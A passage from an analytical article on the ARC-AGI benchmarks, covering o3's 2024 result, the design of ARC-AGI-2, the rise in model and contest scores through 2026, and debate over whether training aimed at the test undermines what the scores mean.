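OpenAI disclosed little about o3's design. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that OpenAI had built o3 by scaling up this training. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for the released o3 adds that the training teaches models to write a long chain of thought before replying, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Neither source explains how 1,024 samples became one answer.

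Chollet speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while working on each puzzle, perhaps like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games. A second model would judge each line of reasoning, and the system would extend the promising ones and abandon the others. Chollet regards each chain of thought as a small program written in English, so o3 would be doing the program search that he had recommended for years.

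Lambert thought it was misguided to infer that o3 used an elaborate search. At about $5,000 per task and $60 per million tokens, he reasoned, o3 would have written about 80 million tokens per answer. People had imagined a search because no model could write a single chain that long. But 80 million tokens divided among 1,024 samples is about 78,000 each, and ARC Prize's counts give about 56,000, which a model can write in a single chain. OpenAI had already published o1 scores based on a majority vote among 64 samples. The simplest explanation is that o3 answered each puzzle 1,024 times independently and submitted the most common answer, which is also how Mitchell understood the samples.

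The running times are consistent with Lambert's account, since 170 times as many samples took only about eleven times as long, as expected if most of them ran in parallel. A tree search can also run in parallel, so the times don't rule one out. Still, Lambert's account relies only on what OpenAI had described, while Chollet's assumes an extra component for which there was no direct evidence.

As a hypothetical example of voting among samples, suppose each sample has a 10% chance of producing the correct grid, and the remaining 90% is spread over many wrong grids, each with at most a 3% chance. With six samples, there is a 53% chance that the correct grid never appears. With 1,024, it appears about 100 times and the most common wrong grid about 30 times, so the vote is almost certain to pick the correct one. But if one wrong grid had a 12% chance, extra samples would make the vote more likely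 to pick that grid.

Voting can only select the answer that the model already produces most often. Greenblatt's procedure could check its programs by running them, whereas o3 apparently had only its own reasoning. That makes o3's 75.7% with six samples more impressive than a similar score from a search with a checker. However, a commenter in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that a single attempt must seldom succeed on the puzzles that o3 solved only with 1,024 samples.

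Going from 6 samples to 1,024, a little over seven doublings, raised o3's score by 12 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling at lower scores. But the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

### Chollet's verdict

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He thought o3 could combine pieces of stored knowledge into a new solution, which he had said language models could not do. He also thought that scaling up GPT-4 would never have produced such scores, and concluded that "architecture is everything".

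The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If McAleese's description is right, o3 was the same kind of model as o1 with more reinforcement learning, and the important change was in training. Greenblatt's results with GPT-4o had shown that more computing at test time also helped older models considerably. Chollet had said in June that a high score would need checking before it counted in favour of language models. In his December article he announced a breakthrough but noted that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 without ARC training.

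François Chollet did not think that o3 was AGI. He wrote that passing the test was never meant as proof of AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles even with 1,024 samples. Simon Willison reproduced one in which the solver has to draw lines between pairs of blue squares and make any rectangle that a line crosses blue as well. He was reassured that he could solve it when o3 could not, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

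Chollet's other reason was that early trials suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. If anything, his estimate for o3 was too high, since the version that OpenAI released scored below 3%. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

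He also acknowledged that ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated, since a large ensemble of low-budget entries to the 2024 competition could now score 81% on the private tasks. Each entry had far fewer resources than o3, so a score around 80% did not require a new kind of model. However, the ensemble combined systems that many teams had built specifically for this test, while o3 was a general-purpose model.

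### Other reactions

Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into the ARC result. He wrote that AI has a long history of people saying a benchmark would require superintelligence, then being disappointed by the system that beat it. He was more excited by o3's 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%.

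Mitchell found the performance "quite amazing" but thought it broke one of the assumptions that had made the puzzles interesting to her, that solving them should not take enormous amounts of computing. She at first called o3's method brute force, then settled on "heuristic search" because a trained model generates each attempt intelligently. She most wanted to know whether o3 had grasped the concepts behind the puzzles. An earlier AI system played the video game Breakout extremely well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, apparently because it had never learned what a paddle was. She proposed testing o3 on variations of puzzles it had solved and on the same concepts outside the grids. The ARC score cannot substitute for either test.

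Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, who work at Lab42, the laboratory that ran the ARCathons, argued that the puzzles themselves allowed a shortcut:

1. Every ARC rule is a combination of operations from a small, finite set, so the solver never has to work out how to represent the problem.
2. Each demonstration input has exactly one correct output, so the solver can test any candidate rule before submitting an answer.
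3. A system with enough computing can therefore try combinations until one fits, which is what they took o3 to be doing.
4. Most problems in ordinary life come without a ready-made set of operations or a way to test solutions in advance, so this method cannot lead to AGI.

The first two steps of the argument describe the format well, although even a finite set of operations yields too many combinations to try them all. The third is doubtful because it assumes that o3 searches through possible rules, and under majority voting nothing outside the model tests the candidates. The model can check a rule against the demonstrations in its chain of thought, but a person solving the puzzle does that too. Still, the argument gives a good reason to doubt that skill at the puzzles carries over to messier problems, however the solver works.

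Mike Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, explained the jump differently. He found that language models did much worse on ARC puzzles as the grids grew, while size made no difference to people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. In his view, o3 was the first model that could reliably handle grids of the usual size. If so, part of its gain came from reading the grids properly, and the earlier low scores had understated how well models could reason. It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from better reading of the grids and how much from better reasoning.

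The most sceptical commenters on LessWrong took the price as a sign that o3 relied on brute force, which would work only on well-posed problems. One of them acknowledged that the score on a test of real software repairs had also risen with o3, from 48.9% to 71.7%, which he considered significant but not a qualitative change. Another replied that the result was not AGI but ruled out a few of the places where AI research might have reached a limit.

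### The 300 training puzzles

ARC Prize labelled the o3 results "tuned" because, it said, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 tasks) and had shared no further details. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that this raised serious questions about the announcement, and that a true AGI would not need to train on such tasks.

Rythm Garg of OpenAI played down the training on ARC tasks, writing that the 300 tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that OpenAI had done no further ARC-specific training on the final model, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC while training it. In the livestream, however, an OpenAI speaker called ARC-AGI "a benchmark that we've been targeting", before Altman stepped in to say that the company had done no specific work on it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI routinely trains on material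 from many benchmarks, but then the puzzles were more familiar to o3 than the word "novel" implies.

Mowshowitz thought the disclosure counted in o3's favour. Earlier record-holders such as MindsAI had trained on far larger collections of synthetic puzzles, and the public training set is meant for training. This is a fair defence against the charge of cheating, but it doesn't show how much the 300 puzzles contributed, and Mitchell asked for a comparison that would.

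Ord suspected that training on 300 ARC tasks contributed a lot to o3's result. After ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3's price tenfold in March 2025, its chart showed o3 barely above the trend of the o1 models, and he argued that the ARC training could easily account for the remaining difference. (He called the 300 tasks part of the public "test set", but they came from the training set.) His argument has since weakened, because the o1-pro price used in that chart no longer applies. At $80 per million tokens, o3 costs only a third more than in the original estimate, which had shown it well above the o1 trend.

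### The retest of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores than in December 2024. On the same 100 semi-private tasks, o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers to only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Correct answers to all seven would have raised the score to 60%.

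At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right. ARC Prize kept this score off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered quickly tended to be the easy ones.

The released model was not the one that ARC Prize had tested in December, and OpenAI confirmed several differences:

- It was a different model, which could also take images as input.
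- It used less computing for each answer.
- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely because the tasks are public.
- OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products.

The retest doesn't show that the 300 training puzzles caused the gap between 75.7% and 53%, because other things changed at the same time and any of them could have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of training, OpenAI would have had to run the December model with and without the 300 puzzles, at the same number of samples. Ord noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had published no such comparison.

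In the retest, a model without direct ARC training scored 53%, against 5% for GPT-4o, so most of the rise during 2024 did not depend on those 300 puzzles. The retest also shows that the December scores came from a demonstration, since nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 for months after the announcement, and the model released later was about as good at these puzzles as o1 pro, according to Knoop's list.

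### The fall in price

In December 2025, a year after OpenAI announced o3's result, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for the company's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's calculation that the newer model was about 390 times more efficient than o3, which had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task.

The 390-fold ratio depends on the choice of o3 figures. With the $30,000 estimate, it would have been about 2,600. Both ratios use o3's least efficient run as the baseline, which used 170 times as many samples as the six-sample run to score 12 points higher. The six-sample run cost $27 per task at the o3-pro price, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher for less than half that. This is a substantial improvement for one year, but far less than 390-fold.

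*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the fall in cost mostly to running fewer samples in parallel, rather than to any breakthrough in algorithms. Token prices support the claim about samples. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, so $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, little more than one of o3's 1,024 samples. The price may include some hidden parallel work, since Pro cost twelve times as much per token as the standard GPT-5.2. But the survey separates fewer samples from better algorithms too sharply. A system can manage with fewer samples only if each is more likely to be right, which means the model has improved at the puzzles, whether through better reasoning or more practice on similar ones.

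In December 2024, Chollet wrote that people should expect such systems to compete with human workers on price fairly soon. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost about twice the $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid a person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which the survey lists at 84.7%, cost $0.17 per task.

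## ARC-AGI-2, from 3% in 2025 to above 90% in 2026

After o3, scores on the first version of the test had little room to rise. ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3, and reported that the best AI system scored about 4%. By November 2026 the best score was over 95%.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

Chollet and his colleagues had begun work on a successor in late 2021. They kept the coloured grids, the handful of demonstration pairs and the two attempts, but changed the puzzles. They dropped from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 contest, because brute-force program search had been enough to solve them. Four contests had used the same 100 private tasks, and the organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden puzzles. Under the new rules, an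 entry gets one score on the private set, after the contest closes.

To write the new puzzles, ARC Prize studied where reasoning models went wrong. ARC Prize describes four kinds of difficulty:

- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that has its outline.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one ended up.
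- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline decides which side.
- **Symbols that the puzzle itself defines.** Small coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

The grids are also generally larger and contain more objects. Reviewers compared all the surviving puzzles and removed overlaps where a single program would probably have solved two of them.

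Puzzles that combine rules need longer programs, which brute-force search can't feasibly find. With a library of 150 operations, an eight-step puzzle has more than 200 quadrillion candidate programs. The winner of the 2020 contest, a pure search program, scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Scores for systems that relied on language models fell by a similar proportion, and o3 dropped from 53% to 3%.

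### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in a conference room in San Diego. Participants were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their occupation, programming experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to their results, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special knowledge.

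ARC Prize included a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. It reports that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. The leaderboard's "human panel" score of 100% means only that every puzzle had at least two solvers, which was guaranteed because ARC Prize discarded the rest. A puzzle that most people can't solve could still pass this test. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two of nine testers will.

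The average individual scored 60% on the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize. Its later paper reports higher averages (75% when averaged by puzzle), but these seem to cover the whole collection, including a training set where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people found easy. The 60% figure is therefore the better one to compare with a model's leaderboard score, but it is rough. ARC Prize counted any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, and participants had a reason to skip hard puzzles because they had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution. People with more time would probably have scored higher.

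At the launch, ARC Prize claimed that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans". Accuracy does look similar, since LeGris and colleagues' online workers averaged 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with two attempts. But ARC-AGI-2 was harder for people, who took far longer on each task and had more money depending on each answer. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 300 seconds per task, against 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes, which is still about five times as long as ARC-AGI-1 took.

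### The rise in scores

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of thought, scored zero. ARC Prize estimated that the December version of o3 would score 4% with 6 samples. It guessed that the 1,024-sample version might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. The o3 that OpenAI released in April scored 3.0%. ARC Prize does not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a model can get them by solving three or four of the 120 puzzles by luck.

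The 2025 competition ran from March to November and drew 1,455 teams. Each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors, roughly $50 worth of computing, to solve 240 puzzles without an internet connection. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. It built on the test-time training method that won in 2024, adding many synthetic puzzles. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%.

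Commercial models had larger budgets and improved faster. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% that month. The 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| April 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | no figure |
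| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner (private tasks) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | no figure |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | no figure |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | no figure |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | no figure |
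| For comparison | Average participant | 60% | $17 |

The best systems scored a few points below the average human participant at the end of 2025 and about 30 points above it half a year later. GPT-5.2 Pro already cost slightly less per puzzle than ARC Prize's participants, who cost $17. That figure includes their fee for showing up, though, and ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5 per puzzle.

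Since the summer of 2026, ARC-AGI-2 has barely separated the leading models. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, or 111 and 115 of the 120 tasks, a gap that could easily be chance. ARC-AGI-1 is even more saturated. Ten models released between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5% on it, perhaps because the one or two puzzles they miss are faulty. ARC-AGI-2 still separates lower-scoring models. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% in September, and Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 49.3% in November.

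### Refinement loops

The refinement loop that Greenblatt had built around GPT-4o in 2024 became the standard way to get more out of a model in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two such systems, by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang. Berman's writes its candidate rules in plain English, where Greenblatt's had written Python. For each puzzle it works roughly like this:

1. A language model looks at the demonstration pairs and proposes many different descriptions of the rule.
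2. The system checks every description against the demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs are known. Nothing can run an English sentence as code, so a language model has to follow the instructions and draw the grid.
3. The mismatches go back to the model as feedback, and it revises the more promising descriptions.
4. The cycle repeats until one description reproduces all the demonstration outputs. The system then applies that description to the test input.

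For the small puzzle whose answer is a row of five 7s, a first candidate might be "draw one cell for each colour, in the most common colour". This fits two of the three demonstrations. The system reports the failure on the third to the model, and a later candidate counts objects instead of colours. Pang's system follows the same cycle but writes Python, and it saves useful pieces of code in a library to reuse in later candidates.

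The startup Poetiq put a loop of this type around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and published the code. The model scored 31% at $0.81 per task by itself and 54% at $31 per task with the loop, about 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported about the same accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per task, so the loop's benefit didn't depend on a quirk of one company's model.

Loops of this sort need both a base model that can already propose nearly correct rules and a way to check them. In ARC puzzles, the demonstration pairs provide the check. For most practical problems, somebody has to build a checker first, and ARC Prize expected the cost of doing that to limit what companies automate. The 23 points are therefore a poor guide to how much a loop would add on other problems.

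Reasoning models also refine their answers within the chain of thought. ARC Prize found passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 rejected a solution that broke one of the puzzle's constraints and looked for another. The amount of reasoning varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning, used 138,000. ARC Prize predicted that AI companies would build the outside loops into their own products. GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at half the price without an outside loop, which fits the prediction, but a better model could also explain the result.

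### Tiny networks trained from scratch

A few researchers instead tested how far a system could get with almost no prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, compared with many billions in leading language models. The network starts with a rough answer and working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it uses the puzzle and its current answer to update the notes several times, then uses the notes to improve the answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

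CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author, is nearly a hundred times smaller, with 76,000 parameters. These start as random numbers, and the network trains only on the puzzle it is about to answer. Training searches for the most compact description of that puzzle's grids. The network can describe the grids compactly only if it has picked up the pattern that connects them, and that pattern then supplies the missing output. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

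Costs can be tiny as well. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the public training and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their system evolves short, readable programs and selects for those that compress the puzzle best. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in 30 seconds of processor time each, and combined with NVARC's 2025 entry it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

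All these scores are far below 95%. By Chollet's formula, they may still represent more intelligence per point than a commercial model's scores, because the denominator counts priors and experience, and CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving. The small networks scored at least 80% lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, so learning a puzzle from scratch worked much better for single rules than for combinations of rules.

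### The 2026 competition

Entries to the ARC-AGI-2 track of the 2026 competition again had to run without an internet connection, so they could not call a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams, including Chen's, passed 85%. All the winning solutions are open source. A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than any entry had scored in 2025.

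In 2024 and 2025, ARC Prize offered its Grand Prize to the first team to reach 85%. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a score of 85% earned a $150,000 bonus, which Faisal says the four teams shared, and the $275,000 Grand Prize went to the best written account of a solution. This change matters to anyone who had bet on the prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize.

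Chen's score is in one respect better evidence than GPT-6.2's, because the private tasks never leave ARC Prize's control, while some of the semi-private ones may have leaked. Chen's offline result therefore makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for high scores. But contest entrants build their systems for this one kind of puzzle, so a contest score is not evidence of ability at anything else, whereas GPT-6.2 is a commercial model that people also use for ordinary work.

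The result also tests ARC Prize's claim from a year earlier that existing methods needed only engineering to reach 85% accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently would take new science. Four teams then reached 85% within the contest's computing limits in twelve months. Either the new ideas came quickly or closing the efficiency gap was also largely a matter of engineering.

### Low scores as an argument against near-term AGI

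In the spring of 2025 none of this had happened, and the scores near zero looked like good news for sceptics. The argument soon appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users often debate when AGI will arrive. Yarrow (2025), in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, put the two ARC tests at the head of a list of reasons for the prediction in the title. The same writer, under the full name Yarrow Bouchard, built a second post in May on a single result. Bouchard (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reasoned in four steps:

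1. Ordinary people average 60% on these puzzles, and o3 scores 3%.
2. Today's models are therefore far from human-level general intelligence.
3. Models have become only somewhat better in the past two years and will probably become only somewhat better in the next two.
4. So there is no reason to expect progress fast enough to reach AGI within five years.

Bouchard was clear that a high score would not make a system AGI.

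The second step was a sound judgement of the models of May 2025, with two qualifications. First, ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids, which Bober-Irizar had found to be a handicap for language models but not for people, so some of the gap between 3% and 60% may come from trouble reading the input. Second, the puzzles are harder than Bouchard thought when he wrote that anyone, "even a kid", could do one in a few minutes. David Mathers, a commenter with an Oxford doctorate, then tried the one with the colour key and could not solve it in that time. Bouchard tried it too and missed one of its rules.

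The third step held up badly. Bouchard had called the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard a better gauge of progress towards AGI than any other known benchmark, and its best score then rose from 3% to 89% in thirteen months. The 3% score was no guide to how fast scores would rise. Patel had made the same point to Chollet in 2024, when scores on the first version were flat. Bouchard's one checkable guess, that the top score might still be under 60% on 1 January 2026, was right, as the top score was then 54%.

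Low scores on the new test were also weak evidence of slow progress because of how ARC Prize designed it. ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that older methods could solve and written new ones around the failures of the models of the time. Scores on such a test start near zero whether models are one year or twenty years away from solving it. A commenter under the April post suggested that models might learn to solve such puzzles within a generation or two and then jump to very high scores, as they had on many other benchmarks, and this is roughly what happened.

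A low score can count against classifying a system as AGI even though a high score does not prove that it is AGI, just as good eyesight is necessary for driving but not sufficient. In a forecast, however, a high score must also count in favour of AGI, and Bouchard accepted in the comments under the April post that one would show incremental progress towards it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and thinks models have a 50% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026. If failure would lower their AGI estimate to 10%, success must raise it to 30%, because the two outcomes must average to 20%. People can disagree about how far the estimate should move, but anyone who lowered it because o3 scored 3% should have raised it after the 2026 scores.

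In January 2026, after another commenter pointed out that the top score had reached 54%, Bouchard raised a different possibility, that AI companies might be making their own versions of the puzzles and training on them. If so, the rise would reflect practice more than a growing ability to handle new problems, and practice adds experience but not intelligence under Chollet's definition. This defence is coherent, but it depends on how much the models had practised.

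## Training aimed at the test, and what it does to the meaning of a score

Bouchard suspected that AI companies practise on puzzles they make themselves. ARC Prize (2025) had already written that models seemed to be overfitting to both versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". If so, a score of 95% might reflect preparation more than an ability to learn new skills. How much this matters depends on the kind of preparation.

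### Four kinds of preparation

People who say a model "trained on the test" may mean that it trained on the public training tasks, that it trained on large numbers of similar synthetic tasks, that the evaluation tasks leaked into its training data, or that its developers designed their method around the format. The small puzzle whose answer is a row of five 7s helps to distinguish these meanings. Its rule is to count the objects and draw that many cells in the colour of the largest one.

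Training on the public training tasks is within the rules, and OpenAI used 300 of them for o3. A model could learn from them that an output may be smaller than its input, or that touching cells of one colour usually form an object. People know most of this before they take the test, so the training mainly brings the model's starting knowledge closer to theirs. The model still has to find the rule of the five 7s for itself.

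Synthetic look-alikes go further, because computers can produce them without limit. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) lists several generators. RE-ARC produces fresh examples for all 400 of the original training tasks. BARC has language models write new tasks from descriptions of about 40% of those tasks, although some of the new ones are faulty. Suppose a model has practised on thousands of puzzles in which a count sets the length of a row and a comparison sets its colour. It then only has to recognize that idea in a new puzzle, rather than discover it from three examples. A high score then shows that the model can solve unseen puzzles of a familiar kind, which is less than Chollet meant by acquiring a new skill.

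Leakage can make a score worthless. A model that has stored the row of five 7s can reproduce it without looking at the examples. In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 by replaying human players' moves. The public evaluation tasks are the most exposed to leakage. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq, the startup whose refinement loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, noted that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The article attributes this to contaminated training data, but on ARC-AGI-1 part of the gap exists because the hidden tasks are harder.

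A developer can also put the knowledge into the method around the model instead of the model itself. Greenblatt gave GPT-4o a list of the connected shapes in each grid, which would strongly hint that the puzzle of the five 7s is about objects. Refinement loops check candidate solutions against the demonstration pairs, and test-specific harnesses can supply whole strategies. Hiding the tasks doesn't prevent this, since a method built for the format works just as well on unseen puzzles. The score then partly reflects the developer's knowledge. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that its ARC solver is specialized but the larger system behind it is meant for general use.

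So two systems with equal scores may have had very different amounts of preparation for the test. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends that anyone comparing ARC systems identify how new the tasks were and how far the solver had been adapted to them. Outsiders usually don't know either of these things about commercial models.

### Green is 3 and magenta is 6

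ARC Prize sends a puzzle to a language model as rows of digits. People see the same puzzle as a coloured picture, where by convention 3 is green and 6 is magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. Yet in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while reasoning about one of the puzzles.

Someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would get both right about once in 90 guesses. The model had almost certainly been trained on ARC data and recognized the format.

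*ARC Prize 2025* treats this as a sign of knowledge-dependent overfitting. A knowledge-overfitted model succeeds on new examples only because they closely resemble what it has practised, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Knowledge-dependent overfitting requires hidden tasks that are very similar to the public ones and a model that has trained on a great deal of public material. ARC Prize believes that both conditions hold for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't say how much the overfitting raised scores.

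By matching the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's sets, ARC Prize also made the public set a better guide for anyone preparing for the hidden one.

The colour finding is weak evidence for the larger claim. Programs and papers about the puzzles use the colour code, so a model trained on much of the web could learn it without anyone aiming at the test. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help solve the puzzles, since their colours are arbitrary.

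Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute ran a more telling check in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They replaced every digit in the puzzles with a punctuation mark, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and changed nothing else. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort on the public evaluation tasks, twice with digits and twice with punctuation marks.

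| Public evaluation tasks | Digits | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on the first version and between 57% and 75% on the second. The researchers, who call the experiment preliminary, conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to the digits. That is plausible, but language models also read huge numbers of digit tables in code and data and very few grids of punctuation marks, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with ARC. The loss also doesn't measure the whole effect of training on look-alikes, because the check can't detect practice that taught the model rules it can apply in any notation.

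### Chollet's charge of guessing in advance

Chollet made a stronger accusation in a March 2026 interview with the business magazine Fast Company. wjfox, funkervogt and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a thread on a futurist forum. Chollet believes that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" (not a disclosed figure) on computing in 2025 to train models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more training data. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing", which works "by trying to guess in advance every possible task".

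In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains how a company could do it:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is possible because an ARC answer is either right or wrong.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and start again with the improved model.

Repeating this enough times yields millions of solved puzzles. If enough of them closely resemble the hidden ones, the model has little left to work out during the test. The 2020 contest winner searched for a program after seeing each puzzle, whereas this method does the searching beforehand and stores the results in the model's weights. It also makes the cost per task misleading, because that figure excludes what the company spent preparing for this particular test.

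On the forum, funkervogt predicted that the same thing would happen with ARC-AGI-3. Models would score high, enthusiasts would announce AGI, and Chollet would say that the companies had gamed the test and release a fourth version. The worry behind the joke is reasonable, because anyone can attribute any high score to practice. Critics who do so need to make a prediction that could turn out false, such as that models that master the grid puzzles will fail on an unfamiliar format that requires the same core knowledge. In March 2026 that prediction looked right, as the leading models scored below 1% on the new interactive games. But the games also require exploration and planning, so reliance on practice may not explain the failure. By September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the hidden games. ARC Prize called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but denied that it was AGI.

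Several replies to Chollet are worth taking seriously.

A score of 95% on the hidden tasks is some evidence that a model can combine ideas in ways it hasn't practised, but practice may cover much more of the test than a count of possible puzzles suggests. Ten million practice puzzles would cover less than a billionth of the eight-step programs that a library of 150 operations allows, and ARC Prize had removed overlapping puzzles from the test. Puzzle writers don't pick programs at random, though. They choose rules that people find natural, and there are far fewer of those.

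Adults also come to the test with practice. They have spent decades sorting, counting and comparing things, and may have met similar puzzles at school, so a fair test-taker need not start from nothing. But this is a weaker defence of targeted training, because a person's experience comes from ordinary life and serves thousands of other purposes. At ARC-AGI-2's average of 2.7 minutes per task, a person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to get through a million puzzles.

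**Making up practice problems is a way of learning.** Students do it before exams, and we don't consider their grades fraudulent. Test-time training, which Chollet welcomed, does the same on a small scale for each puzzle. A model trained this way has learned something, but the comparison with students doesn't settle how efficiently it learned, and Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. Engineers also chose what the model practised. A system that noticed its own weakness at grid puzzles and set itself exercises would have a better claim to general intelligence than one whose developers chose the exercises to raise its leaderboard score. The method also depends on checking answers automatically, which isn't possible for most skills that people learn.

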